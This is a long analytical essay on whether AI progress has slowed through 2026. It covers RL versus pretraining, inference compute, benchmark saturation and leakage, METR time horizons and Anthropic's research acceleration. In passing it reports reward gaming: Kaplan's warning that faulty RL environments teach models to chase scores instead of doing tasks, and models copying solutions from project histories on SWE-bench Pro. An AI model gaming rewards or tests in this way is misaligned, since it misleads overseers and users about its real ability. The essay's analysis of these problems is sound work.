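From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose by 15.5 points and the loss did not change. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points without long reasoning, so pretraining still helped. But o3 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 from a clearly weaker base. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A safety limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

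Anthropic calculated these scores itself, testing Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. Comparisons between models from the same company are therefore more reliable than comparisons across the two companies. Epoch AI's own version of the index provides a rough outside check, with a score of 147 for o3, close to Anthropic's 149.

o1 had both better training and longer answers, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the gain. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no extended reasoning mode, scored 2.9 points higher than its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with such a mode, gained another 7.6 points. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning accounted for the larger gain, because Anthropic also changed other things between those models.

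### Whether RL only brings out what the base model could do

Even if every number in the table is correct, RL may not have taught the models anything. The base models may already have been able to solve the problems, and RL may only have made them do so more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at the same problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

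The RL-trained models did much better than the base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose that before RL a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 70% of attempts but never solves B, because training has made the unusual approach that B needs too rare.

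| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 3% | 35% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved on a test of school mathematics. The base model had solved 25 of these, and had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so luck does not explain the result. They also found that the base model already gave reasonable probability to the reasoning that its RL-trained version wrote. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

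These were open models of modest size, and the RL runs were small by the standards of OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the coding models trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps. Yue and colleagues said that larger-scale RL, and tasks with many rounds of action, might give a different result. Later in 2025, Nvidia's *ProRL* reported that a much longer run enabled a small model to solve some logic puzzles that its base model failed however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, in this case by training on problems in a planned order, or curriculum. This is a sensible remedy for the zero-advantage problem, because a model that fails at every hard problem can learn from easier ones until it sometimes solves the hard ones.

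The distinction between new and existing ability also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it finishes about one job in a million. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the model will finish two jobs in three. None of the steps is new to it, but the base model was useless for the job, and most people would call the change a gain in capability. *AI in 2025* similarly argues that the theory that pretraining caps what RL can do implies little, even if it is right. The work of Yue and colleagues is better evidence about how one kind of RL worked in early 2025 than about where progress must stop.

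### Whether the gains were a one-time catch-up

RL on checkable problems started with very little compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute on RL can increase that amount tenfold, and then nearly tenfold again, before RL takes up most of the total. After that, RL compute can't grow faster than the company's supply of chips. On this view, 2024 and 2025 brought a one-time burst of improvement that took little compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reasoning training offered, for a time, gains comparable to those from pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost. It quotes McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who saw plenty of easy improvements left but expected reasoning to reach log-linear returns, where each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing power.

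OpenAI's pretraining loss was close to flat until GPT-5.2, in December 2025, so its gains before then came mostly from post-training and inference compute. From GPT-4o to o3, its models gained 22 points on AECI in 11 months, or two points a month. On Epoch AI's index, o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 six months later, a gain of about 1.3 points a month. The two versions of the index are not identical, and rates based on a few models are uncertain, but the figures fit a burst followed by slower improvement rather than a stop.

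OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since early 2026, so its results no longer show how much of the progress comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning (RL). The two may also reinforce each other, because a stronger base model will sometimes solve problems that a weaker one never solves, which gives RL more problems to learn from.

The catch-up argument also depends on RL improving mainly through more computing power. Better methods and training tasks can raise capability without it. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable, had used less than 10^26 operations in training, a threshold about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Kaplan credits fast progress in algorithms, though he adds that experiments, synthetic data and RL still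 need a great deal of computing power. The easiest increases in RL spending are probably over, but other sources of improvement remain.

### How far extra inference compute still helps

In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a broad test of inference compute. The study gave models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. In one of the two conditions, models were also told whether each answer was correct. Six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took five of the benchmarks. The institute already had results on two cybersecurity tests from an overlapping set of models.

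McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if, at the largest budget, it was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Largest budget per attempt (tokens) | Average gain over the usual budget | Curve at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs (short hacking exercises) | 50 million | not given | Rising for all 10 models |
| The Last Ones (a long simulated attack) | 100 million | not given | Rising for 3 of 5 models |
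| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 1.3 points | Rising for all 6 models |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly rising for newer models, flat for the two oldest |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 11.9 points | Flat for most models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
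| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 0.3 points | Flat for all 6 models |

The gains in the third column depend partly on how large the usual budget was. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because the budget rose by little more than a third, from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. At that slope, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. On HealthBench, the budget rose more than 600-fold, but the score hardly changed. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems.

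A flat curve can also have opposite causes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, while the much stronger Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the attack. A different set-up might also make a flat curve rise. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten short attempts and counted a success if any attempt succeeded, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and the newest models did slightly worse with the split budget because they made better use of one long attempt.

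### Whether the running costs are sustainable

Inference compute adds to the cost of every task, unlike pretraining, which a company pays for once. Toby Ord has argued that the costs of AI agents are rising exponentially along with their abilities, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people do. If so, part of the apparent progress since 2024 comes from spending more on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did its own cost analysis and argued instead that models had become more capable without becoming more expensive relative to the people who would otherwise do the work.

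A model needs little computing power for tasks that are easy for it and much more for tasks at the edge of its ability, where it may need many attempts. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%, and the next 12 points took 172 times the computing power. Estimates of the computing power a model needs will therefore be alarming if they are based on the last few points, but modest if they are averaged over everything the model can do.

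McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually did better than older ones at equal token budgets, which is evidence that the gains don't come only from using more tokens. On four of six benchmarks, newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. However, a token from a larger model usually costs more, so equal token counts can mean different prices.

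Ord's concern is therefore more persuasive about the best results a company can announce than about ordinary use. A firm that expects a future model to maintain its payment program needs that model to be cheap enough for routine repairs, and a record score that took a thousand attempts per problem doesn't show that it will be.

### What happens where no program can check the answer

A program that marks legal advice or a company's strategy is much harder to write than one that marks mathematics or code. *AI in 2025* judged it still unclear, after two years of trying, whether RL on checkable tasks made models better at other tasks. It treated xAI's Grok 4 as a major test of scaling up this kind of training, and found that it had excellent benchmark scores but the most uneven abilities of any model. Similarly, OpenAI's human testers in 2024 preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming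 and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

The AECI scores in the table are weak evidence against this objection, because capability indices rely heavily on questions with definite answers. HealthBench is more informative, since another model marks the answers against criteria that doctors wrote. It was the only benchmark on which newer models showed no clear gain in reliability. Yet when the models had ten short attempts at each medical question, the share of questions with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. The models could often write a better answer than their first, but a patient given ten answers has no way to know which one the doctors would prefer.

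Developers are trying to extend RL by building more tasks whose results can be checked. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, simulated tasks that each have their own reward. These can let developers train models on more kinds of work, but a model learns whatever the reward measures. Kaplan warns that a single gap in a reward's design can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task properly, and he connects some recent alignment incidents with faulty environments. In the payment program, a test can easily check that each supplier receives the right amount, but it will catch the duplicate payments only if someone included a slow bank in the simulation.

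## Why flat benchmark scores can mislead

Many claims that AI has plateaued begin with a chart of benchmark scores that climb steeply and then level off. Scores on almost any test would follow this pattern even if models improved at a steady rate. Scores can also rise just because models have become more familiar with a test. Both effects probably influenced scores on SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding ability.

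### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

A benchmark contains tasks of varying difficulty. A weak model solves only the easiest few. As models improve, they reach the many tasks of medium difficulty and the score climbs quickly, but after that only a small number of hard tasks are left. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a logistic formula:

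score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is larger when the tasks are all about equally hard. With a = 1, equal steps of ability give these scores:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | |
| −2 | 12% | 7 |
| −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 |

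Suppose each row is the best model of its year, so that ability rises by the same amount every year. Scores over the first four years alone would suggest that progress was accelerating, but someone who started at 50% would see gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points and might conclude that it was running out. The odds of success (successes per failure) are a better guide, because each year's gain in ability multiplies them by about 2.7 anywhere on the curve.

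The formula simplifies ability to a single number, but its shape fits real results. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) plotted the scores of thousands of open models against the logarithm of their pretraining compute. An S-curve predicted the best scores of the next group of models about as well as a more flexible curve did.

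### Errors in the test lower the ceiling

Few tests allow a score of 100%. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, such as a wrong official answer or two right ones. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors. A model that knew everything would lose most of these marks, which puts the ceiling at roughly 93.5%. A model can exceed that ceiling if it matches wrong official answers by luck or because it saw them in training.

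Marking can be faulty too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists rechecked questions from six physics tests. One marking program had given a model no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79% after the physicists removed faulty questions. This comparison favors the model. The removals shrank the set from 202 questions to 116, while the model's average number of right answers fell from about 96 to 91. The physicists had also examined only questions that the model always failed, so any faulty question it passed stayed in. CritPt, a set of research-level problems, provides stronger evidence. The published score was 32% on 70 problems, but when the physicists marked answers against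 their own solutions, the model scored 83% on 56 of them, before any change to the problems' wording.

### How to measure saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model may still score higher.

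Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio, R. Their index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. To calculate the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that a few very large tests don't distort the comparison. The standard error is then 9 points, R is 0.22 and the index is 0.95.

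Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 scored at least 0.7 on the index, which the study classes as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. The headline figure of "nearly half" is rough because the index depends on how many questions are counted. If all 400 questions counted in the example, the index would be 0.38. When the study counted every question, more than four in five benchmarks changed category, although their order stayed much the same. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark where five models were stuck at 30% would count as saturated, and some of the 29 may have stagnated in this way.

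Older tests were more often saturated, at 55% of those over five years old compared with 43% of those under two. That trend alone was not statistically significant, but age and number of questions were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Questions written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Neither did keeping the questions private, but only four of the 60 tests did so, too few to be conclusive.

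### What happened to MMLU and SWE-bench Verified

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of language models, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in May 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in March 2023, and o1 91.8% in December 2024, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. The formula can convert these scores into steps of ability.

| Average yearly progress on MMLU | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o1 |
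|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 3 |
| Steps of ability, if the ceiling is 100% | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Steps of ability, if the ceiling is 93.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Measured in percentage points, progress slowed by four fifths. It slowed by more than half after adjusting for the S-curve, and nearly all of the slowdown disappears after also adjusting for the faulty questions. The last row is very sensitive to the exact ceiling, so it doesn't prove that progress was steady. But the same three scores are consistent with both a sharp slowdown and hardly any. By then MMLU had been useful for about four years, and developers moved on to harder knowledge tests, such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and to tasks for agents.

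SWE-bench Verified lasted about half as long. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers had checked 1,699 tasks from an earlier test and kept 500. In each task, the model gets a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The best score climbed from 49% in October 2024 to 74.9% in August 2025, but rose only to 80.9% in the next six months.

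OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that faulty tasks could explain scores that looked like a plateau. Engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem report never mentioned that name. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to the maximum.

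Scores then rose above this ceiling. Kaliaperumal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in an independent evaluation in July 2026. With only 15 failures, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Newer models may be better at guessing what badly specified tests require, but memorization probably also helped. OpenAI had already noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and roughly identified the later software version that introduced it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports clear signs of leakage in over 65% of the tasks for every model examined. Scores therefore probably understated progress during the flat stretch in 2025 and overstated it during the final climb.

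OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected good solutions, while others checked so little that incomplete ones passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

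One successor, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks written from scratch. According to *TestJack* (2026), its makers also wrote the checks by hand so that they would accept any correct solution. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares nine models on DeepSWE, and the best five score between 72.6% and 75.2%. With 113 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about 4 points, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models. The scores also can't show whether the remaining quarter of the tasks is solvable.

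### How rising scores can overstate progress

The most obvious cause is that test questions leak into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) detects leaks by giving a base model some worked examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was 85.2%, the highest of four models, but fell to 68.6%, the lowest, when every leaked question was marked wrong. The leaks probably added less than 16.6 points, because the model could have solved some of those questions without having seen them, though the method also misses any leak that the model doesn't reproduce word for word. A DeepSeek base model lost only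 1.5 points when marked the same way.

A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a test without using the test. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, checks for this by changing the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the changed ones. Part of this 15.8-point drop may be because some of the changed tasks are harder. Testing a model that had no chance to train for DeepSWE would show how much, but such a model is hard to find.

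A company can raise its reported score without any special training by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing the luckiest result. Yang and Chen (2026) recount in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on a site that ranks models by people's votes before one release. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the top scorer will on average score about two standard errors above its true level. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates by simulation that choosing the best of 10 versions adds about 100 points on Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind. Experiments on the site confirmed that submitting several versions helps a company get a higher score, even when the versions are identical.

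However, many suspicious scores don't come from memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that models released after the 2025 AIME mathematics exam did better on it than their results on an older test predicted. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes correcting the official answers to a public language test. A model that had memorised the old answers should have lost marks on the 211 questions whose answers changed, but GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5.

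### What a test needs to detect a true plateau

A flat benchmark score shows only that the test has stopped registering differences between models. To conclude that the models have stopped improving, one must also know that the test would have registered an improvement. The test must therefore include valid tasks that the best models still fail but that somebody has solved, which shows that a higher score is possible.

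The best models should also score near the middle of the range, where a gain in ability changes the score most. On a test with 113 tasks, chance alone can easily produce a 12-point gap between two equally good models that score around 60%. A gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% clearly exceeds that. Near the top, the same gain raises the score only from 95% to 98%, while chance can produce a gap of almost 5 points, so detecting it would take several hundred tasks. If several new generations of models, from more than one company, stayed level near the middle of a sound test, that would be good evidence of a plateau in the skill it measures.

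A rising score shows that models have become better at that test. It is evidence of greater capability if the rise also appears on fresh or altered tasks of similar difficulty, and if older models are tested on those tasks with the same token budget. A company that reports such a rise should also report every version it tried.

On most tests, the best models' scores don't stay near the middle of the range for long. On SWE-bench Pro, they stayed there for only eight months. To track progress over several years, researchers therefore have to combine many tests of different difficulty into one index.

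## How fast general capability has risen since 2024

The two main measures of general capability, an index of many benchmarks and the length of the tasks that models complete, have risen since 2024. People disagree about how much faster these measures are rising than before and how much they show about capability outside mathematics and programming.

### How an index joins easy tests to hard ones

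Epoch AI's capability index, ECI, models benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is a model's ability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce the actual scores. No model has to take every test, as long as the tests that different models take overlap. In this invented example, a is 1 for both tests, and the scale starts at the easier test's difficulty.

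| | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Model B | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| Model C | not taken | 73% | 5 |

Model A's 73% on the easy test puts it one step above that test's difficulty, at 1, and Model B's 95% puts it three steps above, at 3. B's 27% on the hard test puts it one step below that test's difficulty, which must be 4. Model C is one step above the hard test, at 5. A and C have no test in common, but B's scores on both tests place them on the same scale. The index shows a gain of two steps from A to B and another two from B to C, even though B left almost no room for improvement on the easy test.

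By convention, ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

### What a 50% time horizon means

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. In METR's first results, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

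By March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software. They ranged from single steps that take a person a few seconds to AI research problems that take most of a day, and none took longer than 30 hours. To set these lengths, METR (2026) times people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the time.

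A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and METR picks the h and β that fit each model best. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the horizon. A larger β means that success falls more quickly as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7 would do as follows:

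| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 81% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 27% |

This model has a four-hour horizon, but it fails almost a fifth of half-hour tasks. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which would be 33 minutes for this model. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and the model itself might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

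### The dispute over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Many people had expected a leap as large as GPT-4 had been, but GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, and many commentators said progress had plateaued. Within a week, Newport published his essay on whether AI would get much better.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's measurements of GPT-5. The model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the previous record holder. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. Some replies compared these figures with *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which progress keeps accelerating. One commenter pointed out that the scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. Another noted that GPT-5 scored 75% on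 SWE-bench, while the scenario required 85% by the end of the month.

Progress can be fast and still fall short of such a steep forecast. Ryan Greenblatt compared doubling times after GPT-5's release, and the last column shows his figures converted into yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Longer run | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
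| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |

Greenblatt found no large jump, however. From o3 to GPT-5 alone, the horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about 200 days, close to the old average. GPT-5 wasn't the leap some people had waited for, but the trend it belonged to had sped up.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes that November. AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), starts from that figure. In January, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The sceptics about *AI 2027* were more accurate on their narrower point, since Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still only a little over an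 hour.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised task suite, estimated the growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of companies' computing power.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A good fit to past scores is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because a curve with enough bends will fit almost any data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead tested how well different curves predicted results that were not used to fit them.

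The analysts used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from individual mathematics questions, and another they built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. They fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models.

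They checked the predictions with an expanding window. For ECI, they fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores. Then they added one more result, fitted the curves again, and repeated this up to the latest model. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They also dropped results one at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time, to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

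Accelerating trends predicted ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index better than a constant rate of progress did. The two-line trend did best across the three measures, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast as other models. However, several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. It also could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the heavier RL and inference compute that arrived in the same months. Although the curves were fitted without the later scores, the analysts chose all eight in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had mattered.

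WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, although the straight line that best fitted its scores kept rising. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not directed their RL at work under such limits. If so, the faster progress would be limited to the kinds of tasks that companies train on, which would be a serious qualification. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

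### METR's November 2026 update on public models

By 2026 the best models had almost exhausted METR's task suite, so in November METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills AI research needs were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The slowdown predicted in the forum post was therefore not obvious by late 2026.

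The models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in 2024 for separating capability from usefulness, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

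### How much faster Anthropic's models were improving

Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

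Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates behind that conclusion. The estimates use AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
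| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR could publish little of its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust, although they can examine the 1.9 figure themselves. METR added that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

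The AECI figures alone allow a different explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, responds to METR's report by separating the companies' trends. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change that year but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's may be the same benefit from large-scale RL, arriving a year later.

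This is a good objection to inferring the effect of AI assistance from the chart. If coding agents had doubled the pace of research by 2026, we might expect OpenAI's trend to have steepened a second time, since its researchers also have strong agents. But nostalgebraist found that the trend was roughly straight after 2024. METR also thought that other factors had probably helped start Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Its claim about AI concerns why the pace was still high a year later, and the evidence for that claim is secret.

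A larger model could also explain some of the rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, the company's larger family of models, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If that fit is right, progress did accelerate, but by less than the headline figure, and part of the year's gain came from a step that Anthropic may not be able to repeat soon.

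*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much help researchers must be getting if AI did double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the removed evidence. Cotra attributes progress to training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

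Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where the two matter equally, AI must multiply researchers' work by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the present figure to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. Both numbers are rough, so their agreement is only mild support. The calculation is more useful for judging METR's attribution, since anyone who doubts that researchers are getting ten times as much done has reason to doubt that AI caused most of a doubling.

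### Why the indices show no break when the loss does

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, started rising faster at the time. In a METR research note of 5 December 2026, summarised by Techkoll, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest a possible explanation: a model's benchmark results depend both on how well its base predicts text and on how well it uses a long output to reason. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so an improvement of either kind raises the score. For example, a hypothetical company might gain 1 point from better prediction and 12 from better reasoning in one year, then 7 and 6 in the next. Its index would rise by 13 points in both years, even though its loss would fall much faster in the second.

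The first half of this idea is well supported, since o3's capability score was 22 points higher than GPT-4o's with almost the same loss. The second half requires gains from reasoning to have slowed just as prediction improved. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and chips from reasoning to prediction, but the published figures don't show whether it did. METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports, and the three researchers present the idea as a hypothesis.

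The two charts may conflict less than they appear to. The break in loss is mainly in OpenAI's models, while nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's had taken the lead on ECI by then. A trend drawn through the best model from any company could therefore miss a change at OpenAI. Both measures were improving, so the mismatch has little bearing on whether progress has stopped, but it matters a great deal for forecasts, because extrapolating the loss gives much faster progress than extrapolating ECI.

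### How far the two measures can be trusted

An index has no natural unit. Suppose the best scores in three successive years are 130, 140 and 155, which looks like acceleration. Another index could rank every model the same way but compress the upper part of the scale, so that the scores become 130, 140 and 150 and the acceleration disappears. The ranking doesn't show which scale is right. A steeper rise on any one index is therefore weak evidence that progress has accelerated, and agreement between indices counts for less if they share many tests.

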